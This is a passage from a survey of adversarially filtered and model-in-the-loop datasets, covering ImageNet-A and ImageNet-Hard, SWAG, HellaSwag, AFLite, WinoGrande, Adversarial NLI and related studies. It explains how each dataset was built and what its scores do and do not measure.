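A high score on ImageNet-A means that a model doesn't share most of ResNet-50's failures there. The score doesn't measure how many failures of its own the model has, because the images were selected using ResNet-50's mistakes. Finding that out requires a new search for images that the model itself gets wrong.

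Taesiri and colleagues built ImageNet-Hard by using CLIP to filter existing test sets, including ImageNet-A. They kept a picture only if CLIP misclassified all 324 crops of it. They also added pictures with artificial fog, snow, blur and other distortions, so not every picture in the set is a natural adversarial example. After people checked the doubtful labels, 10,980 pictures remained.

CLIP scored 1.86% on ImageNet-Hard. AlexNet, a 2012 network that is far weaker on ordinary pictures, scored 7.34%, and ResNet-50 scored 14.74%. The best result was 39%, from a version of EfficientNet-L2 that uses pictures 800 pixels wide. CLIP ranks low partly because it was used to select the pictures, and ResNet-50 ranks last on ImageNet-A partly for the same reason. Some answers were also wrongly counted as errors, since the researchers estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong or unclear.

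Very little of ImageNet-Hard can have come from ImageNet-A. CLIP classified at least one of the 324 crops correctly for 98.45% of the images in ImageNet-A, so only about 116 were left to include. The search that built ImageNet-Hard therefore mostly found failures that the ResNet-50 search behind ImageNet-A had not.

*NaturalBench* (2024) applies a similar idea to models that answer questions about pictures. It searched photographs that people had already captioned for pairs that CLIP and another model, BLIP-2, matched with the wrong captions. The two photographs in such a pair usually look alike. Annotators removed the pairs in which one caption fitted both photographs.

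ChatGPT then read the two captions and wrote questions with a different answer for each picture, such as "Are the two people looking in the same direction?" Two annotators had to agree on every answer. The main English set has 7,600 question-picture pairs, in groups made from two pictures and two questions. The photographs are unmodified, but ChatGPT wrote the questions, so the set fits the definition of natural adversarial examples only loosely. The questions also weren't chosen using the mistakes of any question-answering model.

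A model gets a point only if it answers both questions correctly for both pictures, so it can't do well by guessing from the question alone or by always answering "yes". Random guessing gets all four answers right 6.25% of the time. People scored 92.1%, while GPT-4o, the best model in the original tests, scored 39.6%. A June 2025 version added Gemini 2.5 Pro at 47.3% and OpenAI's o3 at 55.1%. Newer models probably score higher.

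The scoring makes the gap between o3 and people look bigger than it is on single questions, where o3 was right 86.1% of the time and people 97.5%. If o3's errors were independent, it would get four answers right in a row about 55% of the time, which is almost exactly its score.

Much of the remaining difficulty comes from a tendency to repeat one answer. When the researchers adjusted GPT-4o's output so that each group had two answers of each kind, its score rose from 40.5% to 75.6%. This overstates the improvement a little, because the adjustment allows only six of the 16 possible combinations of answers, which raises the chance score to about 17%. It also requires information about which questions belong together, which a model would not have in ordinary use. Even so, GPT-4o's output often favored "yes" more strongly for the correct picture when it answered "yes" to both.

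ImageNet-Hard and NaturalBench show that searches with newer models still found plenty of failures after accuracy on ImageNet-A had risen. Most of the failures in ImageNet-A were specific to one generation of classifiers, and later models overcame them with more data, larger networks and better training. But a lower error rate mainly means that the next search takes longer. Filtering with ResNet-50 kept 11% of the 81,413 dragonfly photographs. A model that failed on one in 200 would still leave about 400, five times as many as the researchers finally picked, although a larger share of them would probably have wrong labels.

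## Automatic filtering of language datasets

Language researchers began filtering datasets because models were doing suspiciously well on them, often by using accidental cues rather than the understanding that the designers wanted to test. Filtering out the items with such cues leaves a harder dataset. Like the search behind ImageNet-A, this method discards items that a model gets right, but only the easiest ones.

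### Right answers from half an item

The 2015 dataset SNLI contains about 550,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, a model must decide whether the second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The answer depends on both sentences, but in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) found that RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, scored 72.0% when it trained and tested on hypotheses alone. It scored 92.6% with both sentences, and guessing would score about a third.

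The cues, which researchers call annotation artifacts, come from the habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses. Adding "not" is an easy way to write a contradiction, and if enough writers do it, a model can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever a hypothesis contains the word. For example, one SNLI pair has the premise "The dog is catching a treat" and the hypothesis "The cat is not catching a treat". It is labeled a contradiction, although strictly speaking both sentences could be true.

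### SWAG

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) tried to keep these cues out of a new dataset, *SWAG*. Each question gives a video caption and the beginning of the next caption, and the model picks the most likely of four endings. For example, after a woman takes a seat at a piano on stage, the right ending is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". Most of the right endings come from the videos' real captions, and a small language model wrote the wrong ones.

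Machine-written text has its own recognisable style, which could become a new cue. The researchers therefore generated far more wrong endings than they needed and used an algorithm, adversarial filtering, to pick the ones that were hard to detect:

1. The language model writes 1,023 wrong endings for each question, and the algorithm provisionally assigns nine of them to it.
2. The algorithm splits the questions at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, and trains a classifier on the first part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
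3. For each test question, it looks for assigned endings that the classifier scores below the real one. It replaces two of these easy endings with unused ones that the classifier scores higher.
4. It makes a new random split, trains a new classifier and repeats the process until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

The algorithm splits the data differently each time, so every question eventually lands in the test part, and a classifier trained on any portion of the finished dataset should do badly on the rest. A single fixed split would produce a hard test set but leave the cues in the training set.

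The classifier combined four simple models that could detect only style. The first used the lengths of the texts and how predictable they were to the language model, the second used the words in the ending, the third used short runs of words, and the fourth used the pattern of the 100 most common words. Filtering reduced their combined accuracy from about 60% to nearly chance. Filtering against the first model alone was not enough, and accuracy fell much further once the other three were added.

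Paid workers then saw each real ending alongside five machine-written ones and picked the best two. Their picks included the real ending 73.7% of the time, and the researchers kept it as the right answer only in those cases. The 113,000 finished questions cost $23,000.

People scored 88% on SWAG, and the best model scored 59.2%. A simple program that uses words and short phrases scored 29.0%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The same program scored 67.0% on SNLI from the hypotheses alone. However, a stronger network given only SWAG's endings scored about 43%, so some cues remained. Zellers and colleagues acknowledged that the dataset probably still had subtle artifacts.

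### BERT and HellaSwag

Google's language model BERT soon scored over 86% on SWAG, almost as well as people. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how. They trained and tested BERT on the endings alone, and its accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 74.8%. When they kept the context but shuffled the words in each ending, accuracy fell by less than 10 points. With shuffled endings and no context, BERT still scored 60.4%, more than the best earlier model scored with the full text.

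SWAG's main fault was its pool of wrong endings, which a better filter model could not have fixed. The researchers ran adversarial filtering again on video captions, with a large version of BERT as the classifier. When the wrong endings came from SWAG's language model, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, no matter how many endings the algorithm replaced. SWAG's language model seems to have written everything in a style that BERT could detect. Accuracy fell below 30% with endings from GPT, OpenAI's first large language model.

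HellaSwag uses GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT to filter them. Its questions come from video captions and WikiHow how-to articles. BERT's accuracy after filtering rose with the length of the WikiHow endings, from about 35% with one sentence to 40% with two and 50% with three, because a longer text gives GPT more chances to make a noticeable mistake. HellaSwag uses two-sentence endings for the WikiHow questions, which people still found almost trivial to answer.

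The video captions were harder for people, who at first got only 60% of those questions right. Over several rounds, workers rated the wrong endings and the researchers replaced the ones that seemed realistic. The researchers kept the questions workers agreed on most. This raised people's accuracy to 94%. It also raised BERT's, from 25.5% to about 52% in the finished test set. Many of BERT's apparent failures had probably come from wrong endings that were as sensible as the real one.

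HellaSwag has 70,000 questions. On the 10,000 in its test set, people scored 95.6% and BERT 47.3%. BERT was the filter model but still did better than every other model in the comparison, unlike ResNet-50, the filter model for ImageNet-A. HellaSwag's filter used freshly trained copies of BERT to find what a model could learn from the dataset, and weaker models could learn even less.

Zellers and colleagues estimated that a model would need a billion hours of training on one graphics processor to match people on HellaSwag, unless methods or hardware improved. They expected future models to find new cues, and recommended using better models to build another dataset whenever that happened.

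### AFLite

HellaSwag's method needs a program that can keep writing wrong answers, and it retrains BERT in every round. AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering) needs neither the program nor the retraining, and it only removes items from an existing dataset. *WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced AFLite, and Le Bras and colleagues later worked out the theory and tested it on other datasets.

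1. Train a large language model on a small sample of the dataset, then set that sample aside.
2. Use the model to turn every other item into a list of numbers, its features. These stay fixed from now on.
3. Split the items at random into a training part and a held-out part. Train a linear classifier, which simply gives each feature a weight and adds them up, on the training part, and record its predictions for the held-out part. Do this many times with different splits.
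4. Give each item a predictability score, the share of its held-out predictions that were right.
5. Remove the k items with the highest scores, but none with a score below a threshold τ.
6. Go back to step 3 with the remaining items. Stop when fewer than k items reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

For SNLI, Le Bras and colleagues used 64 linear classifiers per round, each trained on 50,000 items, with k = 10,000 and τ = 0.75. Linear classifiers on fixed features train quickly, so this takes far less computation than retraining BERT.

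The theory starts from the result an ideal filter would achieve. Let S be a set of items and T a random part of it to hold out. Let M_T be the classifier trained on the rest of S, and acc(M_T, T) its accuracy on T. The quantity to minimise is the expected held-out accuracy:

R(S) = E_T[acc(M_T, T)]

A high R(S) means the features contain patterns that carry over from one part of the dataset to another. The ideal filter would find the subset S with the lowest R(S) among all subsets of at least n items.

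No computer can do this exactly for a large dataset. The number of possible held-out parts of a subset S grows exponentially with the size of S, and the number of subsets to compare grows exponentially with the size of the dataset. For example, there are more than 10^150,000 ways to choose 182,000 items from SNLI's 550,000.

The first difficulty has a way round it. If all held-out parts are the same size and equally likely, the expected accuracy is just the average of the items' predictability scores:

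R(S) = (1/|S|) Σ s(i)

Here s(i) is the probability that a classifier predicts item i correctly when i is in the held-out part. AFLite estimates each s(i) from random splits instead of trying every possible split. It deals with the second difficulty by removing the most predictable items first. This isn't guaranteed to find the best subset, because each removal changes the next classifiers' training data and therefore the scores of the remaining items.

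A made-up example with six items shows why AFLite works in rounds. Each classifier trains on two items and predicts the other four. There are 15 such splits, and each item is held out in ten of them. AFLite may remove two items per round, and the threshold is 0.75.

| Hypothesis | Label | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is outdoors. | Contradiction | 10/10 = 1.00 | Removed |
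| The dog is not running. | Contradiction | 9/10 = 0.90 | Removed |
| No one is eating. | Contradiction | 8/10 = 0.80 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| A person is outdoors. | Entailment | 6/10 = 0.60 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Two friends are arguing. | Entailment | 3/10 = 0.30 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| The man is asleep. | Contradiction | 0/10 = 0.00 | 1/3 = 0.33 |

Three items reach the threshold in the first round, and AFLite removes the top two. The remaining four items can be split in six ways, and each item is held out in three of them. "No one is eating" is now hard to predict, because the other items with a negative word are gone and the classifiers can't learn the cue. No item reaches 0.75, so AFLite stops. R(S) has fallen from 0.60 to 0.50, the same as guessing between two labels. Removing all three negative sentences at once would have discarded "No one is eating", which is no longer easy to predict once the other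 two are gone.

AFLite keeps "The man is asleep," which the classifiers never classified correctly in the first round. The method cannot distinguish difficult items from mislabeled ones.

Le Bras and colleagues also tested AFLite on artificial data, where they knew which items contained cues. They arranged points in concentric circles, which no straight line can separate, and gave three-quarters of the points extra features that revealed their class. Across four versions of the data, a linear classifier scored 74% to 84% before filtering and 51% to 53% after it. A classifier that can learn curved boundaries lost only 6 to 13 percentage points. AFLite thus removed most of the value of the cues. A suitable model could still do the remaining task, although filtering had made it harder.

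### Results on SNLI

Le Bras and colleagues used features from RoBERTa to make two filtered versions of SNLI. The mild version kept 182,000 training items and the strict version kept 92,000. They used the strict version to measure how much harder the dataset had become.

| | All 550,000 items | Random 92,000 | Filtered 92,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 57.0% |
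| RoBERTa, hypotheses only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

RoBERTa lost only about four points when trained on a random subset of the same size, so having less training data explains little of the 30-point drop. Filtering in rounds made a clear difference, since RoBERTa still scored 72.1% when the researchers removed the most predictable items in a single pass with one model. On two similar datasets, AFLite lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from over 90% to 66.2% and 77.7%.

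The score from hypotheses alone fell a long way but stayed above a third. Some of the excess over a third may be due to the mix of labels, since many more of the remaining items are labelled "neither". People's accuracy fell too, by about 10 points. Le Bras and colleagues accept that AFLite may remove items that are easy for good reasons, along with those that contain cues.

Lower accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the filter removed the right items. A better test is to train a model on the filtered data and evaluate it on datasets that other researchers collected separately, which are less likely to have SNLI's cues. Le Bras and colleagues ran this test with the mild version. One of their test sets, HANS, includes hypotheses that reuse words from the premise but don't follow from it. The others cover particular kinds of reasoning and deliberately added difficulties such as typing errors.

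| Test | Trained on all 550,000 | Trained on filtered 182,000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS: same words | 88.4% | 94.1% | +5.7 |
| HANS: run of words from the premise | 28.2% | 46.3% | +18.1 |
| HANS: complete phrase from the premise | 21.7% | 38.5% | +16.8 |
| Diagnostics: knowledge of the world | 51.8% | 53.9% | +2.1 |
| Diagnostics: logic | 57.8% | 58.7% | +0.9 |
| Diagnostics: who did what to whom | 72.6% | 69.9% | −2.7 |
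| Diagnostics: word meanings | 65.7% | 66.5% | +0.8 |
| Stress test: competence | 77.9% | 79.1% | +1.2 |
| Stress test: distraction | 73.5% | 72.0% | −1.5 |
| Stress test: noise | 79.8% | 79.5% | −0.3 |

Only the gains on HANS are large, and the other changes are under three points in either direction. The HANS gains are consistent with what the filter removed. The discarded items tended to share more words between premise and hypothesis, so the remaining data gives a model less basis for treating shared words as a sign of entailment. But the HANS results varied a lot between training runs, and the 38.5% is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 15 points. The filtered model also gained between 0.8 and 6.6 points on the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, after further training on each round.

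On most of these tests, models trained on the filtered data did about as well as models trained on the full dataset. That is still a good result, because the filtered data has only a third of the items. On HANS, models trained on a random subset of 182,000 items scored 25 to 38 points lower than those trained on the filtered subset.

### Dropping easy items and keeping hard ones

AFLite can also filter images. Le Bras and colleagues used it to select 40% of ImageNet's training images and trained EfficientNet-B7 on them. The model scored 10.4% on ImageNet-A, compared with 8.5% after training on a random 40% and 20.6% after training on all the images. Selecting less predictable images helped a little, but much less than training on the full set.

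AFLite's filtering rule is far milder than ImageNet-A's. With a threshold of 0.75, AFLite keeps an item that its classifiers get right 74% of the time, whereas ImageNet-A excluded a photograph if even one crop was classified correctly. RoBERTa still answers 62.6% of the strict SNLI set correctly, so a dataset filtered this way is a harder sample of ordinary items, only some of which are natural adversarial examples.

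ImageNet-A's filter tested what a network had already learned, whereas AFLite's score depends on how well other items in the same dataset predict the answer. A reasonable item can score high just because the dataset contains thousands like it. AFLite is therefore better suited to removing repetition and cues that give away the answer than to finding a model's mistakes.

### WinoGrande

Sakaguchi and colleagues first used AFLite to build WinoGrande, a larger version of the Winograd Schema Challenge. Experts wrote the original's 273 problems to test common sense. One reads "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", and the question is what "it" refers to. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. A model that ignores that word will get exactly one of the two sentences right.

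By 2019 language models scored around 90% on a variant of the challenge. Some of the problems contained cues to the answer, despite the experts' care. In a similar dataset, one problem asks whether "predators" refers to the lions or to the zebras they ate. A model can get this right just because "predators" often appears near "lions".

For WinoGrande, paid workers wrote 77,000 questions in pairs of nearly identical sentences. To encourage variety, they had to include a word from a randomly chosen WikiHow article. Other workers checked the questions, and about 53,000 passed. The researchers trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of these and used it to compute features for the other 47,000. They then ran AFLite on those features, with 64 classifiers per round, k = 500 and τ = 0.75, which left 12,282 questions.

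Many of the removed questions had a cue in their emotional tone. In one, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because it finds them "exciting" or "dull". The positive word goes with the toy it loves and the negative word with the one it ignores. AFLite kept a question with no such match in its wording, which asks whether Robert, who wakes at nine, or Samuel, who wakes at six, has less time to get ready for school.

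Sakaguchi and colleagues measured how differently the features were distributed between questions whose correct answer was the first option and those whose correct answer was the second. The difference was 2.53 before filtering, 2.51 after random removal, 2.42 after a filter based on associations between single words and answers, and 0.12 after AFLite. A large fall is to be expected with AFLite because it works on the same features, but the comparison does show that most of the cues were not in single words, so simple word statistics would have missed them.

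The filter could also remove one sentence of a pair and leave the other, and about a third of the remaining questions have no partner. These questions lack the original design's protection against models that ignore the key word.

People scored 94.0% on WinoGrande, where random guessing would score about 50%. The best model scored 79.1% after training on about 41,000 questions, including those that AFLite had removed, and 59.4% after training on 800.

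### HellaSwag and WinoGrande since then

Language models have since caught up with people on HellaSwag. GPT-4 scored about 95% in 2023, according to systems-analysis.ru's *HellaSwag Benchmark*, four years after the estimate of a billion hours. It scored 87.5% on WinoGrande. Newer models are much stronger, so HellaSwag, at least, can probably no longer tell the best ones apart.

HellaSwag scores may also be a weaker measure of common sense than the designers hoped. In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) repeated the test that had exposed SWAG's weakness, removing the context from HellaSwag's 10,042 validation questions and giving ten models little more than the endings. On average, 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. Without the context, the models got between about a third and 70% of the questions right, depending on the model and how it was asked, compared with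 25% for guessing. Replacing the context with meaningless placeholder text had a similar effect.

A model that gives the same answer without the context may still use the context when it has one, because the context and the ending's style may both point to that answer. The version of Qwen 2.5 that scored about 70% from the endings alone scored 92% with the full question, but it could get much of that score without reasoning about what happens next. The filter had removed most of the cues that BERT could learn in 2019, but newer models can evidently find others in text that GPT wrote in that period.

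Length is one of these cues. A small Llama model was right 72% of the time when the correct ending was the longest and 59% of the time when a wrong ending was the longest.

Chizhov and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check every question. It found at least one nonsensical wrong ending in 84.5% of them, other endings as good as the official one in 21.1%, and a wrong official answer in 3.7%. The last figure may be too low, since the researchers told Claude which answer was supposed to be right. The nonsensical endings are partly deliberate, because HellaSwag's designers wanted endings that people would find ridiculous but BERT would not reject.

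Claude also marked 39.7% of the contexts as ungrammatical, including nearly all those from video captions. Chizhov and colleagues attribute the poor grammar to GPT, but GPT wrote only the wrong endings, so it more likely comes from the original captions.

To fix this, they filtered the dataset again. They removed questions with faulty text, disputed answers or very uneven lengths, and then any question that at least seven of the ten models could answer without the context. This left 1,525 questions, 15% of the original set, which they call GoldenSwag. Small models score below chance on it without the context, but the last step made this likely by removing questions that most of the models could answer that way. *HellaSwag-Pro* (2025) tested 41 language models on seven kinds of variant question in English and Chinese and found them "far from robust".

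The evidence against WinoGrande is less clear. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) rewrote WinoGrande's validation sentences so that the missing word came at the end. They dropped 82 faulty questions and tested several families of models on the rest. Every model did worse on the rewritten sentences. Llama 2 70B fell from 78% to 70%, and OPT 66B from 69% to 58%.

Memorising the original sentences doesn't seem to explain the fall. Gevers and colleagues searched the public training data of two other model families and found none of the validation questions in one collection and 22 in the other. The models trained on the second collection did not do significantly better on those 22. Most models also did worse on rewritten versions of 100 test questions whose answers had never been public.

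However, the researchers changed the scoring method along with the sentences. For the original questions, they put each option in the blank and measured the probability the model assigned to the words after it. In the new sentences nothing follows the blank, so they measured the probability of the option itself, which may favour short or common words regardless of the sentence's meaning. Some of the rewritten sentences also sound unnatural. Gevers and colleagues acknowledge both problems and plan a version that keeps the original scoring, which would show how much of the drop comes from the wording.

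## People writing inputs until a model fails

In model-in-the-loop collection, people write new inputs against a live model, so they can find failures that an existing dataset doesn't contain. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) presents what is still the best-known example, a dataset of the same name.

Adversarial NLI uses the same three-way natural language inference (NLI) task as SNLI, but each premise is a passage of several sentences. One passage explains that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The hypothesis "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat" contradicts the passage, but the model labeled it "entailment".

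### A round of Adversarial NLI

Each round went as follows:

1. A paid writer received a passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", which the instructions worded as "definitely incorrect".
2. The writer wrote a hypothesis to fit the label and saw the probability that the model gave to each of the three labels.
3. If the model chose the target label, the writer tried again with the same passage and label, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. If the model chose another label, the writer explained why it might have failed and moved on.
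4. Two other people checked the label of each apparent failure, and a third decided if they disagreed. Writers earned a bonus for every failure that passed this check.
5. The researchers trained a new model on the collected data and earlier datasets, and used it as the filter model for the next round.

The first two people who checked the melee example disagreed about it, and the third sided with the writer.

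The first filter model was a version of BERT. For the second round, the researchers trained several copies of RoBERTa and picked one at random for each attempt, so that writers couldn't rely on a quirk of a single copy. The third round used more heavily trained copies and took passages from news, fiction, debates and how-to articles as well as Wikipedia.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
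| Filter model | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, with more training |
| Most tries allowed | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Mean tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Apparent error rate | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% |
| Verified error rate | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% |
| Mean time per verified error | 199 seconds | 355 seconds | 284 seconds |

The apparent error rate is the share of hypotheses for which the model's answer differed from the writer's target label. The verified error rate counts only the failures that other people confirmed. In the second and third rounds, about half of the apparent failures did not pass this check, which suggests that many of their target labels were wrong or open to dispute.

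The development and test sets contain only verified failures. The training sets also include hypotheses that the model classified correctly, and most of the 163,000 training items are not failures.

### What the error rates measure

These percentages are rates per attempt, and the writers wanted the model to fail each time, so they don't measure how often a model would fail in ordinary use. The BERT model from the first round got only 8.7% of ordinary SNLI pairs wrong. Its apparent error rate of 29.68% depends on the writers' skill, the bonus and how much they learned from seeing the probabilities.

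The rule for when writers stop also affects the error rates. Suppose one writer fools the model on the first try and another stops after ten failed tries. The model's error rate is one in 11, or 9%, although it was fooled on one of the two passages. Writers make more attempts on passages the model handles well, which lowers the rate.

For the same reason, the drop from 29.68% to 16.59% doesn't mean that writers gave up much more often. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a writer would find an apparent failure within five tries 83% of the time in the first round, and within ten tries 84% of the time in the second. This rough calculation suggests that the higher limit made up for the stronger model. The higher limit also accounts for some of the rise in the mean number of tries.

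Error rates are better evidence of progress between models when other conditions stay the same. The second and third rounds had the same limit, and on Wikipedia passages alone the verified error rate fell from 8.07% to 6.92%. The model had improved a little, and the slight rise in the overall rate probably came from the new kinds of passage.

Nie and colleagues also had an expert classify 500 failures from each round by the reasoning they required. In the first round, 38% involved numbers, often dates and ages. The share was much lower by the third round, though the paper reports it as both 10% and 17%. Training on more of these items may have helped the models, but the drop may also reflect the source texts, since Wikipedia passages tend to contain more dates than stories do. In every round, more than half of the failures required outside knowledge or additional facts.

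### Scores on Adversarial NLI

The best RoBERTa model in the original paper scored 73.8% on the first round's test set, 48.9% on the second and 44.4% on the third. Guessing would score about 33%. Even those scores overstate how well the model understood the passages, because a RoBERTa model trained and tested on the hypotheses alone scored 46.3% and 42.8% on the last two rounds, about two points lower than with the passages. Although the writers had made the task hard for the model, their hypotheses still contained cues to the label.

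Small models have improved since then. In *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, one that read the text and one that saw only lists of facts that software had extracted from it. The version limited to these lists scored 48.0% on round two and 44.9% on round three, about the same as RoBERTa. The version that read the text scored 9 to 14 points higher, or roughly 57% to 62% on round two and 54% to 59% on round three.

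The strongest current models are far larger and would probably do much better, but their developers rarely publish scores on this kind of dataset. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) note in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* that attention has moved to broader tests of knowledge and reasoning.

### Stronger filter models and harder questions

Nie and colleagues changed the filter model, its training data and some of the passages from round to round, which makes it difficult to tell what made the items harder. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) changed only the filter model. They used BiDAF (an older network), then BERT, then RoBERTa, all trained on SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

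Writers read a passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer in the text. The model then picked its own answer, and a program compared the two with a word-overlap score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of words in the model's answer that are also in the writer's, and R is the share of words in the writer's answer that are also in the model's. If the writer highlights "New York" and the model picks "New York City", P is 2/3, R is 1 and the score is 80%. The model won if it scored above 40%. Otherwise the question went into the dataset.

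| Filter model | Exact answers on ordinary SQuAD questions | Writers' success rate | Questions that other people could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 65.5% | 59.4% | 88.0% |
| BERT | 82.7% | 47.1% | 85.4% |
| RoBERTa | 86.9% | 44.0% | 82.6% |

Models improved much faster on ordinary questions than against the writers. From BiDAF to RoBERTa, the share of SQuAD questions that the model failed to answer exactly fell by about 60%, while the writers' success rate at making the model fail fell by only about a quarter. The comparison is approximate because the two measures count failures differently.

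Bartolo and colleagues classified 100 questions from each dataset and found that writers who faced stronger filter models used more paraphrase and outside knowledge, and more often required the reader to combine several facts. In SQuAD, 57% of the questions nearly repeated the wording of the passage around the answer, compared with 8% when BiDAF was the filter model. The longest run of words shared by question and passage also fell, from an average of 3.0 words in SQuAD to 2.0 with RoBERTa as the filter model.

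Some of the changes depended on the weaknesses of a particular model. Questions that compare two things made up 11% of the BiDAF sample but only 1% of the BERT sample and 3% of the RoBERTa sample. The writers probably noticed that BiDAF was bad at comparisons.

The questions became harder for people too. The last column of the table counts a question as answerable if at least one of three other people gave a matching answer. The researchers removed unanswerable questions from the test sets, but people's average word-overlap score on the remaining questions still fell from 78.5% for those written against BiDAF to 73.7% for those written against RoBERTa. Some of the added difficulty is therefore unrelated to the models' particular weaknesses.

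### Attacking a detector of offensive messages

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a classifier that people have a motive to deceive. The classifier, a version of BERT trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, marks messages as offensive or safe. The researchers defined a message as offensive if it would be unacceptable in a friendly conversation with someone the sender had just met online.

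Writers tried to send messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. They could earn five points per game and had two tries for each point. After each round the researchers trained a new classifier on the successful messages. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the newest one.

The average score fell from 4.56 points in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The share of messages that succeeded fell from 74.3% to 18.3%. That is a much larger improvement than in Adversarial NLI, perhaps because the first classifier relied so heavily on swear words. Of the offensive messages that other workers wrote without a classifier to beat, 18.2% contained a word from a list of obscenities, compared with only 2.6% of messages in the first adversarial round. Writers in that round instead used more negation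 and more figures of speech, such as "snakes hiding in the grass".

The researchers then showed writers part of a conversation and asked for an offensive reply. The average score rose to 2.89, even though the writers now faced the best classifier from the earlier rounds. A reply such as "Yes, you should definitely do it!" looks harmless on its own, but not as an answer to "Should I hurt myself?" The three earlier rounds had barely exposed this weakness because they used only single messages.

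Retraining also made the classifier flag more harmless comments. On the original Wikipedia data, the final single-message classifier caught 86.1% of the offensive comments, compared with 81.5% for the original classifier. But 28.7% of the comments it flagged were harmless, up from 14.7%. Writers had searched only for offensive messages that the classifier missed, not for harmless ones that it flagged. The researchers added ordinary harmless chat to the training data, but nobody had chosen it to resemble the attacks.

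### Whether the failures make good training data

Nie and colleagues replaced part of a RoBERTa model's ordinary training data with the same amount of Adversarial NLI data. Accuracy on the first round's development set rose from 45.1% to 72.6%, while accuracy on SNLI and a similar dataset hardly changed. In another experiment, adding the new data raised RoBERTa's score on a separate test of reasoning with numbers from 62.1% to 80.6%, but barely improved its scores on tests of negation and misleading word overlap.

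*Beat the AI* reports more mixed results. RoBERTa trained on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions had a word-overlap score of 82.8% on other SQuAD questions. Its score was 80.0% after training on the questions written against BiDAF and 72.1% after training on those written against RoBERTa. The stronger the model the questions were written against, the lower the score on ordinary questions. Adding these questions to the full SQuAD training set instead of replacing it removed this disadvantage.

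These experiments compared datasets that different people had written at different times. Kaushik and colleagues ran a randomised study to isolate the effect of the live model. Of the 984 workers who took part, 741 wrote questions, and the researchers randomly assigned these writers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another a similar model called ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model. All three saw the same passages and received the same base pay, but writers with a model also earned 15 cents for each question it got wrong.

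Each group wrote five questions per passage. If two of the five questions written against BERT fooled it, the researchers put those two in one training set, two random questions from the same five in a second, and two random questions from the group without a model in a third. This produced three sets of about 11,300 questions, with equal numbers of questions for each passage. The researchers did the same for ELECTRA and trained several models on each set.

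The models trained on adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial questions. In *Beat the AI*, for example, RoBERTa trained on questions that had fooled BERT gave exact answers to 21.9% of the questions written to fool RoBERTa, compared with 12.8% when trained on ordinary questions.

On nine of 12 outside datasets, however, a BERT model trained on ordinary questions did significantly better than one trained on questions written to fool BERT, and on six the difference was more than ten points. On a set of biomedical questions, 35.1% of its answers were exactly right, compared with 23.5% for the model trained on questions that had fooled BERT. One of the exceptions was DROP, which tests reasoning with numbers and whose questions were also written against a model.

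The bonus seems to have narrowed what people asked. BERT was apparently good at questions about dates and people, so writers avoided them. In samples of equal size, 148 questions from the group without a model began with "when", compared with 50 of the questions that had fooled BERT.

More surprisingly, random questions from the adversarial groups usually made better training data than the questions that had fooled the model. Wrong labels may be part of the reason, because they are more common among a model's apparent failures, and the researchers had other workers check only about a fifth of the questions. Consistent with this, Nie and colleagues had found verified failures much more useful than their unverified items.

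Kaushik and colleagues ran only one round, against fixed models. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that the benefits take longer to appear, and ran 20 rounds. To make this feasible, they used only ten passages and two labels, entailment and non-entailment. One group of writers worked without a model, another wrote against the same RoBERTa model throughout, and a third wrote against a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses.

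The test set consisted of 979 hypotheses that researchers had written about the same ten passages without using a model. Ordinary data produced the most accurate model for the first four rounds, which fits the randomised study. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the third group's data made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, reaching 84.4% accuracy compared with 93.2% for people. By then, even the data written against the unchanging model did better than ordinary data, so part of the gain came from collecting more data rather than from updating the model.

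Adversarial items took longer to write and check and cost about twice as much, but ordinary data had stopped helping much by the later rounds. The adversarial hypotheses were longer and more varied, and they contained fewer cues to the correct label. A model that saw only the hypotheses scored about 70% on the adversarial data and 75.4% on the ordinary data.

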